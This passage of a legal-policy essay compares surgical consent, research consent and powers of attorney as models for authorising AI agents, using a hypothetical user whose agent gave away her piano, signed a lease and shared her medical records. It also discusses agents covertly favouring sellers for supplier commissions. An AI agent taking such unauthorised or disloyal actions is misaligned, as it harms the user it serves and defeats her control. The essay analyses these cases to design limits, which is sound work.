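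Suppliers of AI agents could adopt two parts of research consent that don't need a committee. They could let users exclude types of action in advance, as a good biobank form lets donors exclude types of research. They could also adapt the American warning that a donor might have refused some of the later studies. Telling users that an agent may do things they would have refused gives them a reason to set limits.

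### Powers of attorney and someone who can owe duties

A general power of attorney is the closest match to Ana's instruction because in both, one agent handles one person's affairs through many unlisted steps. Such a broad grant is tolerable because the agent must interpret it reasonably, act loyally, and pay for any harm he causes by breaking his duties.

Reasonable interpretation could carry over to AI agents, because a judge can decide what a sensible agent would have understood from Ana's words and emails, whether her agent was her brother or a language model. Kolt notes that researchers do not yet know how to establish what an AI agent "knows" or "believes". This is a bigger problem for rules that depend on what the agent sincerely believed than for a standard based on the available evidence.

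Loyalty and liability are harder to carry over to AI agents. The Restatement allows only persons to be agents, meaning individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and obligations. Ana's brother could lose his savings in a lawsuit, whereas the software has no savings. Desai and Riedl (2026) add in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software cannot consent to act for anyone. This may matter less than they suggest, since on Leow's view a principal can confer authority without the agent's consent. But software still cannot owe Ana a duty, whichever view of authority is right.

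The list of acts that require an express grant carries over easily to AI agents, because it limits the agent whether or not the agent is loyal. The rest of the model works only if a person or company owes the duties that software cannot owe.

### What agency law explains, and where it stops

Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the agent must use discretion, as a human agent would. Kolt argues that law and economics already describe the resulting problems well.

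Unequal information is one problem that could carry over to AI agents. The user may not know beforehand whether a general assistant can do a specialised job, or be able to tell afterwards whether it did the job well. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal facts that she would want to know. The effort of writing instructions is another problem that could carry over. Because a human agent must be loyal, his principal need not list every way he might exploit a gap in the instructions. Without an equivalent duty, the user of an AI agent would have to write a much longer list.

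Kolt does not propose applying agency law directly to AI agents, and thinks its usual ways of controlling agents work poorly on software:

- **Incentives:** a share of the profits motivates a salesman, but software has no use for money. Developers could train an AI agent to value its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The fault may also be a lack of competence, which no bonus would cure.
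- **Monitoring:** people cannot follow an agent that works much faster than they do, and checking everything would defeat the point of delegating.
- **Enforcement:** an AI agent need not fear fines, prison or a bad reputation. Shutting it down may be costly if important work depends on it.

Kolt would therefore train AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more readily. Kolt also suggests presuming that an agent is disloyal unless it can show how its actions served the user. Ana's agent would then have to show how the loss of her piano benefited her.

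The best reply is that these failures concern only the software. The company that sells it does care about fines and its reputation, and it can change how its agents behave. Desai and Riedl make a different criticism, that it is a mistake to look for software equivalents of punishments designed for people. They also find Kolt's principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability too broad for engineers to build to. This is a little unfair to Kolt's proposals for logs and identifiers, which are fairly concrete, but it raises the question of how much engineering can do without new duties.

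### Limits outside the agent

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a description of the harms that designers should prevent. They argue that existing online systems already prevent many of these harms, because an AI agent can usually act only through other companies' software.

In their main example, a historian called Marla asks an AI agent to buy anything it can find on an obscure theory of evolution, but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been raising their prices in response to each other. (A book about flies did reach that price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent tries to buy it, but the price exceeds Marla's credit limit, so her card company declines the payment. She could also have set an alert for purchases above $250, or disputed the charge afterwards.

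A card limit works even if the agent has badly misunderstood its user, which is an advantage over relying on the agent's judgement. But it catches only mistakes that cost a lot at the time of payment. Desai and Riedl mention a reporter whose AI agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking. No sensible card limit would have stopped that purchase, and neither of Ana's limits stopped any of her six acts. A bank can return a payment, but it cannot recover her piano or undo the sharing of her medical history with a clinic.

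Desai and Riedl accept that these systems leave a gap concerning loyalty. Suppose a user asks for a record player costing less than $450, and the agent buys one for $350 when another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent may have chosen the more expensive shop because the agent's supplier receives a commission, or because the shop campaigns against animal cruelty and the agent's training favoured such causes. The user got what she asked for within her budget and may never notice that she overpaid by $50. AI companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to that list. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers. Such an agent works partly for the company that deploys it, even if the user suffers no obvious harm.

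Their other proposal is that an agent should explain its reasoning before taking a step it cannot undo. Suppose a user asks an agent to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m., and the agent plans to use a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The agent could explain that it chose this courier because the user called the job urgent and set no price limit. The user could then correct it before it pays. If Ana's agent had said it took "organise my move" to include getting rid of large furniture, she would have seen the mistake at once.

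One objection is that this brings back per-action approval, which most of Anthropic's testers handled badly. The proposal is more promising if such explanations are rare and cover only serious steps. But Desai and Riedl acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, and that a poor explanation can create unwarranted trust. Ana should therefore judge the proposed act itself, and not approve it just because the reasons sound sensible.

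### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that even a reliable AI agent can act without a legitimate mandate. Mateescu proposes five conditions, without claiming that the list is complete:

- **Authorisation:** the user decides which activities to delegate and can change or revoke that decision. Using a service, or accepting its general terms, is not enough.
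- **Bounded scope:** the agent has clear limits, such as a spending cap or a list of decisions that need fresh permission.
- **Intelligible oversight:** the user can find out what the agent did, on what authority and why, without needing to understand the technology.
- **Contestability:** she can interrupt, refuse or revise what the agent does.
- **Preservation of practical capacities:** repeated delegation does not wear away her ability to supervise and judge.

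Ana authorised a move, and her instruction was more than a click to accept a supplier's terms. But her spending cap only weakly limited the agent's task, and she could not contest the gift of the piano once the charity owned it. Whether she had intelligible oversight depends on the records the agent kept.

Mateescu's fifth condition is the most original and the hardest to defend. A client who has used the same accountant for twenty years may no longer be able to prepare a tax return, yet the accountant still acts with her permission. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. But the survey was not about delegation, and a correlation does not show that using the tools caused the lower scores. A narrower version is easier to accept. Ana must understand leases well enough to recognise a bad one, because otherwise her right to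 object is of little use, but she does not need to remain good at organising moves.

A more serious problem is that an agent could meet all five conditions while its supplier took commissions from removal firms. Good records might reveal the commissions, but none of the conditions forbids them or requires anyone to compensate Ana. Mateescu offers the conditions as an addition to existing standards for AI, so this gap does not refute them, but it does mean they cannot replace the duties behind a power of attorney.

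### Should suppliers owe users fiduciary duties?

If the software cannot owe Ana loyalty, perhaps its supplier should. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that companies that develop AI assistants owe their users duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty requires a developer to use its control over the product in its users' interests. It must not design the product in ways that mainly sacrifice their welfare to keep them engaged or make money from them. Care includes a duty to investigate. A developer that breaks one of these duties wrongs the user, who then has her own complaint in addition to any that a regulator may have.

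*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) supports a similar proposal by comparing AI systems with doctors. Patients depend on expertise they cannot check, so a doctor could exploit them. Fiduciary duties backed by financial penalties protect them from this. Users are in much the same position. Ana cannot inspect the model or its hidden instructions, and would find it hard to tell whether the agent chose the van for her benefit or the supplier's.

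Critics reply that a company cannot be loyal to everyone, because it has shareholders and may supply agents to people with opposed interests. If the landlord uses the same supplier as Ana, one company's software would negotiate both sides of the lease. Kolt quotes Lina Khan and David Pozen's general point that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

This objection is strong against a duty to do whatever is best for every user, but weaker against a duty attached to each task. Property firms already face a version of the problem, and *Rivkin* allowed different employees of one firm to represent rival bidders. A supplier could similarly keep Ana's instructions from the landlord's agent, tell each side that it also serves the other, and refuse commissions that they have not specifically approved.

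Suppliers could try to use their terms to exclude the duty, as the auction house in *Kohler* did. Legislators would therefore need to make a small core of it unwaivable, as the Uniform Power of Attorney Act does. A loyal supplier might still not know what Ana values, so it would also need a duty of care that requires it to test whether its agents tend to give away people's furniture.

### The sceptical view

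A sceptic could argue that the law should not rely on consent to protect users, because users rarely read terms, many approve dangerous commands, and nobody can foresee most of what an agent will do. The law should instead require AI agents to be safe and hold someone liable when they are not, whatever the user agreed to. Much of this argument comes from Kolt and from Desai and Riedl, though they do not dismiss consent altogether.

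Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented a harm and who has the resources to remedy it, so the developer would often be liable. But under ordinary agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control she has over the agent, so a company might escape liability by giving its AI agents more freedom. Kolt also quotes Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's principle that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

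In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl discuss, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl fear that treating AI agents as legal agents would encourage more defences of this kind. They want the companies behind the agents to be responsible, perhaps with legal protection for those that can prove through rigorous tests that they followed good practice.

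The sceptic is right about dangers that no reasonable user would accept, such as an agent that leaks passwords. Ana should not have to forbid that, and her click should not excuse it. But liability for the piano depends on what she wanted. If she had asked the agent to find the piano a good home, the same email would have done what she wanted. A court cannot decide that the supplier owes her compensation without deciding whether she permitted the gift. A regulator could require agents to ask before giving things away, but it could not decide for her whether to permit a gift. Liability also applies only after the harm is done, and money cannot repair some losses.

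Regulation and liability should therefore govern product safety and the supplier's honesty, leaving consent for choices on which reasonable users differ. Research ethics similarly divides decisions between the committee and the donor.

### Ana's six acts under the three models

The verdicts below assume that each model's conditions are met. Under the surgical model, the agent can reach Ana and no emergency has occurred. Under the research model, an independent reviewer compares each step with "organise my move". Under the third model, Ana has signed a general power of attorney under the Uniform Act, her brother is the agent, and the £4,000 cap limits only what he spends during the move.

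| Act | Surgery | Research data | General power of attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a van for £1,900 | Permitted, because it is the procedure she asked for | Permitted, because it fits the stated purpose | Permitted, as an ordinary contract within the cap |
| Ending her broadband contract for £120 | Permitted, as a normal part of leaving a flat | Permitted, because it fits the purpose | Permitted, because the agent may cancel contracts |
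| Giving her piano to a charity | Not permitted: it is a different procedure, and he could have asked | Not permitted: disposing of her property goes beyond moving it | Not permitted: gifts need an express grant |
| Signing a twelve-month lease at €1,100 a month | Not without asking, since the length of the lease was a foreseeable choice | Fits the purpose, but she needs notice while she can still refuse | Permitted, unless he knew that she expected a shorter or cheaper lease |
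| Sending her medical records to a clinic | Not without asking, since the move did not urgently require it | Not permitted: nobody told her which records might go to whom | Doubtful, because the power covers property and money, not medical decisions |
| Handing part of the job to another AI agent | Only if she had agreed who would do what | Not permitted if it passes on her data, since she was not told about other recipients | Not permitted: delegating authority needs an express grant |

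All three models permit the van and the broadband but not the gift of the piano. Their agreement about the gift is informative because the reasons differ. The surgical model rules it out because Ana was available, the research model because it falls outside her purpose, and the power of attorney because legislators have singled out gifts as dangerous.

The surgical model handles Ana's lease better than a general power of attorney does, because it makes the agent raise foreseeable choices beforehand. A general power of attorney lets an agent rent a home, and Ana's spending cap applies only to payments, so it does not limit the €13,200 that the lease commits her to over the year. If the cap had also covered commitments, her brother would have had no authority to sign.

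Whether Ana's AI agent was entitled to use a second one depends on what the second agent did. Someone who holds a power of attorney may hire help, so Ana's brother could pay a firm to compare removal prices, but he could not let the firm sign contracts in her name. Ana's agent was likewise hiring help if it asked the second agent only to collect quotes. But if it gave the second agent her payment details and let it choose a firm, it was passing on authority that she had given only to the first agent.

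### A grant that would have settled most of them

Ana could have prevented most of these disputes with a page of instructions, or less:

> Organise my move from Leeds to Lisbon by 1 June.
>
> 1. You may hire movers, and end my household contracts in Leeds from the day I leave.
> 2. You may spend or commit up to £4,000 in total. Count every payment a contract will require, not just the first.
> 3. Before signing a tenancy, tell me its length and full cost and wait for my answer. A tenancy I approve does not count towards the £4,000.
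> 4. Do not sell, give away or throw out my belongings unless I have agreed.
> 5. Send my personal documents only to people who need them for the move.
> 6. You may use other agents to collect prices. Only you may book, pay, sign or share my documents.
> 7. If you are not sure I have permitted something, ask. If I cannot answer in time and waiting would do serious harm, choose the step that is easiest to undo.

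The first two lines clearly cover the van and the broadband fee, which leave £1,980 of the limit. Under line 3, Ana would have learned of the €13,200 while she could still refuse, and line 4 would have prevented the loss of the piano. The second AI agent could have compared removal firms but not booked one. Lines 4 and 6 are based on the express-grant list, line 5 on research consent forms, and line 7 on emergency medicine.

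These instructions define what the agent may do, but its email access would still let it break them, so the supplier would have to build in a check for the more serious ones. The grant also has no line about commissions. It would not need one if Ana's brother were acting for her, because his duty of loyalty already covers commissions. Until suppliers owe a similar duty, Ana has to think to include that line herself.

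It remains unclear whether Ana's instructions cover her medical records. A clinic needs some of them to take her on as a patient, but finding a doctor may or may not be part of "the move". Even if it is, the clinic may need only her prescriptions and allergies, while the file in her inbox covers twenty years. Under line 7, the agent should ask if it is unsure, but it will not be unsure if it regards registering with a doctor as a normal part of moving abroad. Ana could add a line about medical records, but the next doubtful document might be the bank statements that a landlord asks to see.
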